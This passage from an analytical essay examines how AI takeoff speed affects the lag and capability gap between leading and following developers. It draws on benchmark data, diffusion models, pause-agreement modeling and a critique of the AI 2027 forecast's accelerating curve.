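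These rates imply different lags. Suppose a follower's compute stays at a fifth of what the leader used for a given model. The follower could match that model after about 11 months if the compute required falls sixfold a year, seven months if it falls 15-fold, and under five months if it falls 60-fold. The highest rate applies to a low score far from the frontier, so it is the least reliable guide to a race between leaders.

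Catch-up progress also comes from both the follower's own research and diffusion. For example, Mertens and colleagues count the use of a "teacher" model as part of a company's private technique, although the teacher may be a rival's model. If a follower saves compute by copying a better model's answers, it would lose those savings once there were no better models to copy.

### Before and after April 2024

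Progress sped up partway through the record, which allows a weak test of the models. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. If diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month and the follower's own research speeds up along with the leader's, the lag should stay the same while the gap in index points nearly doubles. If a fixed compute ratio and shared software determine the lag, the lag should nearly halve. The gap would then stay the same, as long as each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of index points.

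A rough calculation from Epoch AI's scores and release dates compares the best open model with the best model overall on each day. The open model counts as level only if its score is strictly higher.

| Period | Rise in the best score | Average gap | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 0.3 points | 11 points | At least 6 months |
| April to December 2024 | 16 points | 5 points | 8 months |
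| 2025 | 12 points | 5 points | 5 months |
| January to June 2026 | 7 points | 9 points | 7 months |

Neither prediction fits, because the gap shrank by about half after April 2024 instead of doubling or staying the same, and the lag shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's average of three months for 2023 to 2025 doesn't show these changes because it combines data from before and after April 2024 and uses the more lenient rule.

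Most of the early gap came from GPT-4, which was far ahead of every open model in March 2023. The best score then hardly moved for almost a year while open models improved, so the frontier's faster average growth after April 2024 began just as open developers were closing the gap.

In the later rows, the gap looks more like the product of lag and speed. It grew from 5 points in 2025 to 9 in early 2026, mostly because the lag grew from five months to seven. But there are so few leading models that one release can reverse an apparent trend. Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 reduced the gap to 5 points and the lag to a little over four months.

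### A leader that nearly stood still

Catch-up time assumes that the leader halts, and the year after GPT-4 resembles such a halt. When GPT-4 appeared, the best open model was 16.5 points behind. No open model scored higher than GPT-4 until July 2024, 16 months later, when Meta released Llama 3.1-405B. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports a similar delay of more than a year on WeirdML, a separate benchmark.

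Under Gan's equation, such a gap closes quickly at first and slowly near the end. With his δ of 10.6 percent and a catch-up time of 16 months, about a quarter of the gap would have remained after nine months, but about half did. This slower start would be consistent with developers relying mainly on their own research and continuing to increase it.

This is still poor evidence against Gan's diffusion term. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130 points, a range more than half as wide as the original gap. Closed developers had also continued their research, though they released nothing much better. A point may also represent a different amount of research at one end of the index than at the other.

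In cybersecurity, UK AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed models by six to ten months, while the 2026 open models lagged by four to seven months. Faster diffusion or stronger research by the followers could explain why the lag shrank even though closed models' cyber capabilities were advancing rapidly. But the institute warned that the result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

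### What released models leave out

Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which makes the lag look shorter. CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be level with models two months old on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but with models eight months old on CAISI's own tests. DeepSeek itself put the lag at three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. If such tuning has become more common, the measured lag could stay the same while the real one grows.

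Distillation can have a similar effect, because it may copy a better model's performance on common tasks but not the abilities behind harder ones. Kimi K3 was only 5 points behind on Epoch AI's general index, but according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it performed significantly below the newest leading models in cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. Gan's δ would include this kind of learning, but a single value cannot represent abilities that spread at different speeds.

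All these measurements also depend on when companies release their models. Suppose the leader uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, while the follower releases its own immediately. If the measured lag is seven months, the real lag is ten. The difference matters most in a takeoff, because an unreleased model can already speed up its developer's research.

The measured lags also come from years when people did most AI research. Once AI does most of it, the follower's own research may depend more on its chips, and the leader may share less. A modeler can use seven months as China's lag at the start of a takeoff, but the measured lags are no reason to hold it constant afterwards.

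## Which correlations survive a change of assumptions

A measured lag between two developers can set their starting positions in a model, but it doesn't show how a faster takeoff would change the lead. That effect differs between model variants, and some apparent correlations result only from how modelers sample their parameters.

### The effect of a faster takeoff in each variant

The table shows whether each measure of A's lead rises or falls when the takeoff is faster. B starts the takeoff six months behind in the rows where the two share nothing, and A has a constant multiple of B's compute in the rows where they share software. The rows on diffusion use the resting gap between developers that advance at constant speeds. In the other rows, the lag is measured when B finishes the takeoff and the gap when A finishes it. The catch-up time assumes that A halts when it finishes.

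| What the model assumes | Calendar lag | Capability gap | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical developers, fixed compute | Unchanged | Up | Unchanged |
| B has less compute, both amounts fixed | Down | Up | Down |
| Equal, growing compute; faster because research is more productive | Up | Up | Up |
| Equal, growing compute; faster because compute grows faster | Down | Up | Down |
| Shared software, constant compute ratio | Down | Unchanged | Down |
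| Fixed diffusion rate; only A's research speeds up | Up | Up | Up |
| Fixed diffusion rate; A's and B's research speed up equally | Unchanged | Up | Unchanged |
| Diffusion speeds up as much as both developers' research | Down | Unchanged | Down |
| Weight theft | No model | No model | No model |
| Identical developers with a software ceiling | Unchanged | Up when A reaches a given level, down at a late date | Unchanged |

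When developers share nothing, an identical B repeats A's path and stays six months behind, but A makes more progress in those six months if takeoff is faster. If B has less compute, it falls further behind throughout the takeoff, so a shorter takeoff adds less to its lag. If both have equal, growing compute, the correlation between takeoff speed and lag reverses, because B gains on A throughout the takeoff and has less time to do so when the takeoff is shorter.

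The lag shortens again if the takeoff is fast because compute is growing, since B then has much more compute at each level than A had. If research capacity doubles every three months instead of every year, A needs only about nine months to finish. B starts six months late, so the gap when A finishes still rises, from 0.48 to 0.67 of the takeoff. If capacity doubled faster than about every two and a half months, the lag would begin to lengthen again, because the takeoff would end too soon for B to benefit from the added compute.

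If competitors share the same software and the ratio of their compute stays constant, the gap in effective compute is fixed, and faster growth shortens the lag in months. The catch-up time after the leader, A, halts also falls if software keeps improving at the same pace. The lag doesn't change if the takeoff is short only because its two milestones are close together in effective compute.

If the diffusion rate is fixed, A's advances take the same time to reach B even when A speeds up, so B's lag in time grows slightly. That increase disappears if B's own research speeds up equally. The lag shrinks only if diffusion speeds up as well, and no model calculates whether it would. If diffusion sped up more than research did, the capability gap would also shrink.

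The effect of the leader's growth rate on the follower's lag also depends on the form of the diffusion term. When the leader's technology grows exponentially, faster growth slightly shortens the lag under the Nelson–Phelps form but can lengthen it without limit under the logistic form.

**Weight theft.** The effect of takeoff speed depends on when the theft happens, and no model calculates that timing. Suppose A has twice B's compute, they share nothing after the theft, and B steals A's weights six months before A finishes. Whatever the takeoff speed, B is 1.8 months behind when A finishes and would need 2.5 months to catch up, so a faster takeoff widens the capability gap. If B instead steals the weights when A reaches a certain capability, a takeoff twice as fast halves both the lag and the catch-up time and leaves the capability gap unchanged.

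If software progress has a ceiling, developer A is further ahead of developer B in a faster takeoff when A reaches any given level, but both also approach the ceiling sooner. At a late enough date, the gap is therefore smaller than in a slower takeoff.

The widening gap is the most robust result in the table, but it depends on the starting lead being fixed in months. If otherwise identical developers instead start with a fixed difference in software, doubling takeoff speed halves the time lag and leaves the gap at each level unchanged.

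### When catch-up time and lag separate

Catch-up time moves in the same direction as the lag in every row that has an answer, but the two can move in opposite directions if both developers pause. The lag, which is the time since A was at B's present level, then grows by a month every month, while growing compute shortens the time B would need to catch up.

Gan models two countries that agree to pause, with a catch-up time that falls during the pause. Each country needs time to respond if the other secretly resumes. Under the payoffs and monitoring costs he assumes, the agreement can hold only while the follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up, which in his baseline is true until month 18.9 of the pause.

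He then changed his inputs one at a time. The length of the takeoff hardly affected that date, but doubling compute every three months instead of every six moved it to month 10.9. The source of the follower's progress mattered even more. If diffusion supplies 41 percent of that progress instead of 81 percent, the agreement can hold only until month 2.5, even though the follower still starts six months behind. A conclusion about pauses can therefore hold across different takeoff speeds but fail when diffusion supplies a different share of the follower's progress.

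### How sampling creates a correlation

When modelers simulate many takeoffs, their choice of which quantities to draw at random can produce a correlation between speed and gap. For example, four simulated takeoffs could cover every combination of a lag of 3 or 12 months and a speed of 1 or 4 units of capability a month. The slow takeoffs would have gaps of 3 and 12 units, and the fast ones would have gaps of 12 and 48. The average gap would be four times as large in the fast takeoffs, even though speed and lag are unrelated.

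This follows from the identity gap = lag × average speed. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Write s for the standard deviation of the logarithm of speed, l for that of the lag, and ρ for the correlation between the two logarithms. The correlation between the logarithms of speed and gap is

(s + ρl) / √(s² + l² + 2ρsl)

The s in the numerator is the direct effect of speed on the gap. The other term, ρl, reflects any tendency of faster takeoffs to have longer or shorter lags.

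| Spread of the lag compared with the spread of speed | Correlation of speed and lag | Correlation of speed and gap |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0.71 |
| Equal | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| Twice as large | −0.6 | −0.12 |

If a modeler draws speed and lag independently with equal spread, speed and gap correlate at 0.71 by arithmetic alone. The correlation stays positive when faster takeoffs tend to have somewhat shorter lags, and turns negative only when lag falls proportionally more than speed rises. In the last row, a takeoff that is 1 percent faster has a lag about 1.2 percent shorter on average, so the gap tends to shrink slightly.

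A modeler could draw the compute ratio k instead of the lag. With shared software, the gap is ln(k) and the lag is ln(k)/g, where g is the growth rate of effective compute. If the modeler draws ln(k) and g independently, again with equal spread in their logarithms, speed and gap are uncorrelated, while speed and lag have a correlation of −0.71.

Both modelers draw their inputs independently, yet one finds a strong correlation between speed and gap and the other finds none. Independent sampling therefore builds in an assumption about what speed does not affect, and a modeler needs a reason to assume this is the lag rather than the compute ratio.

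### How two models draw their parameters

The Full Takeoff Model and the AI Futures Model don't include competing developers, so their simulations can relate takeoff speed to the arrival date of advanced AI but not to one developer's lead over another. In both models, takeoff tends to be faster when advanced AI arrives earlier, though for different reasons.

Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations of the Full Takeoff Model using the ranges Davidson chose. The draws are not fully independent, because the effective compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks limits the gap between that requirement and the one for automating 20 percent of them. Davidson explains that if full automation needs only 100 times as much effective compute as today's largest training run, the gap must be less than a factor of 100. A lower requirement for full automation therefore both brings it forward and shortens the takeoff.

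Davidson finds a strong relationship between the difficulty of full automation and takeoff speed across the simulations. One reason is that when full automation is easier, developers have more room to increase spending quickly. If AI can perform 20 percent of tasks early, the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, and developers can raise that share rapidly during the takeoff.

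The sign of the correlation reverses if the compute requirement for full automation is held fixed. Suppose full automation needs 10^36 FLOP. If the distance is four orders of magnitude, AI that can do 20 percent of tasks needs 10^32 FLOP and can help with research the rest of the way. If the distance is two orders of magnitude, that AI needs 10^34 FLOP, so it arrives later and has less time to help. The shorter distance speeds up takeoff but delays full automation, as Davidson points out in his *Takeoff speeds report*.

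The two results are compatible. Someone who learns only that full automation will come early should expect a faster takeoff, because full automation probably requires relatively little compute in that case. But someone who already knows how much compute it requires should expect a faster takeoff to come later.

The sensitivity analysis supports this explanation. The compute requirement had the largest influence on takeoff speed, and it also affects the date directly. Epoch AI ran a second set of simulations with more aggressive assumptions about this requirement alone. It called its analysis of which parameters matter most "superficial," so the ranking is less certain than the mechanism.

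The percentiles in *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results from the model, don't show how the date of full automation correlates with takeoff speed, because each column is ranked separately. The 10 percent row lists full automation in 2029 and a takeoff of 0.8 years, but the two figures need not come from the same simulations. For the same reason, the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years even though the median dates for 20 and 100 percent automation are five years apart. The takeoff figures also leave out simulations in which full automation does not arrive by 2100.

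A correlation that holds for one measure of takeoff may also be weaker for another that uses different milestones. Across the page's five measures, the median ranges from 2.1 years, for going from a twofold to a tenfold increase in cognitive output, to 4.3 years, for going from 20 to 100 percent automation of AI research.

In the AI Futures Model, early arrival of the superhuman coder goes together with a fast takeoff partly because the modelers imposed a link between coding and research taste. Some parameters also make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder arrives, so they bring its arrival forward and speed up what follows.

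The combined effect of the shared parameters and the imposed correlation is large. In 17 percent of all simulations, better research taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take no more than about 70 percent as long as the last. That share rises to 35 percent among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. If the modelers drew the coding and taste parameters independently, they would remove the imposed correlation but keep the effect of the shared parameters. Comparing those simulations with the originals would show how much each contributes.

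Kokotajlo has suggested a reason why the correlation could have the opposite sign. If the superhuman coder arrives late, the world will have far more computing power by then. The first methods that work may also use compute inefficiently, which would leave room for large improvements. Takeoff could therefore be extremely fast after a long wait. The model already includes growing compute, so this argument does not refute its correlation, but it is a good reason not to assume that the correlation always holds.

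### When the shape of a curve decides the date

A modeler's choice of curve can matter even more than the sampling. To estimate when the superhuman coder would arrive, *AI 2027* extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. It gave 40 to 45 percent of the weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. In 2025, a pseudonymous computational physicist published a detailed critique of this method and its code.

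The curve was the critic's main target. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

10T × (1 − 0.9^n)

The total time can never exceed 10T. The forecasters set T to 4.5 months, so task length becomes infinite after 45 months regardless of where it starts. Ten doublings take 29 months and 46 take just under 45, so starting 36 doublings further back adds only about 15 months.

Another reader tested this by changing the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is about 36 doublings shorter. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, so the starting length did affect the simulations as a whole, which also used slower curves.

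The critic also objected that the simulations treated the 10 percent as certain. The critic then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points and found that they fit almost equally well, so the data could not determine which was right. By 2030, one curve reaches an infinite task length and the other reaches a task length of only a few months.

Lifland and his colleagues agreed that they had not developed the case for their curve well enough, but they thought it deserved even more weight. They argued that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. They also argued that very long tasks depend mostly on the same planning skills, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should require less new ability than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

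These arguments support acceleration but don't establish its rate. If each doubling took 5 percent less time than the last instead of 10 percent, the curve would become infinite after 90 months instead of 45. So even if the forecasters were right about acceleration, the critic was right that the forecast's precise dates depended heavily on an assumption the data could not support.

The critic also found an error in how the code estimated how much early AI would speed up research. Correcting it delayed the median date by nine months. After all the corrections that followed the critique and another review, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent.

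The AI Futures Model later moved the date again, putting the superhuman coder in December 2031 with every parameter at its median. That is about five years later than on the old model's accelerating curve. Its modelers attribute about one of those years to new parameter estimates and another to slower expected growth in compute and staff. The other three come from changes in how the model represents research, including smaller gains from early AI and the need for compute to run experiments.

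The choice of curve shapes can also create correlations. Suppose a modeler runs half the simulations with accelerating progress both before and after the superhuman coder, and the other half with steady progress in both stages. Simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives early will then tend to have fast takeoffs, even if the two stages are unrelated in reality.

### Why one scenario cannot show a correlation

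A correlation describes how two quantities vary together across cases, so a single scenario cannot establish one. *AI 2027* pairs one takeoff with one path for China's lag. Even if the pair is plausible, we cannot tell from it what the lag would have been in a slower takeoff.

The takeoff forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario varies takeoff speed. But Kokotajlo and Lifland started every simulation with a superhuman coder in March 2027 and left out DeepCent, so their results cannot be used to tell how speed relates to the coder's arrival date or to DeepCent's lag.

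Four forecasters from FutureSearch gave a combined estimate of 0.55 years for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, compared with 0.3 years in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. The scenario has no rule for calculating DeepCent's lag if that step takes almost twice as long. The writers would have to decide whether the extra months let DeepCent catch up, leave it further behind because it lacks chips, or give its spies another chance.

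A second scenario would not help much, because two cases always give a perfect correlation if both quantities differ between them. The AI Futures Project's 2026 story about competing superhuman AIs has a shorter lag, but its rivals are American companies, so comparing the two stories cannot isolate the effect of takeoff speed.

Changes over time within one story can also mislead. In *AI 2027*, the theft of Agent-2's weights cuts China's lag from about six months to two as progress accelerates. Without the theft, and with no other sharing, the lag would have grown, so the drop is not evidence that speed shortens a lead.

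To learn how takeoff speed affects the lag, the writers would have to rerun the scenario with a slower takeoff, keeping China's chips and its access to American secrets the same. Their tabletop exercises could provide this comparison if different groups started from the same position and played takeoffs of different lengths. The organizers would also need to decide in advance whether the theft happens on a fixed date or when Agent-2 reaches a fixed capability, since that choice alone can change the result.
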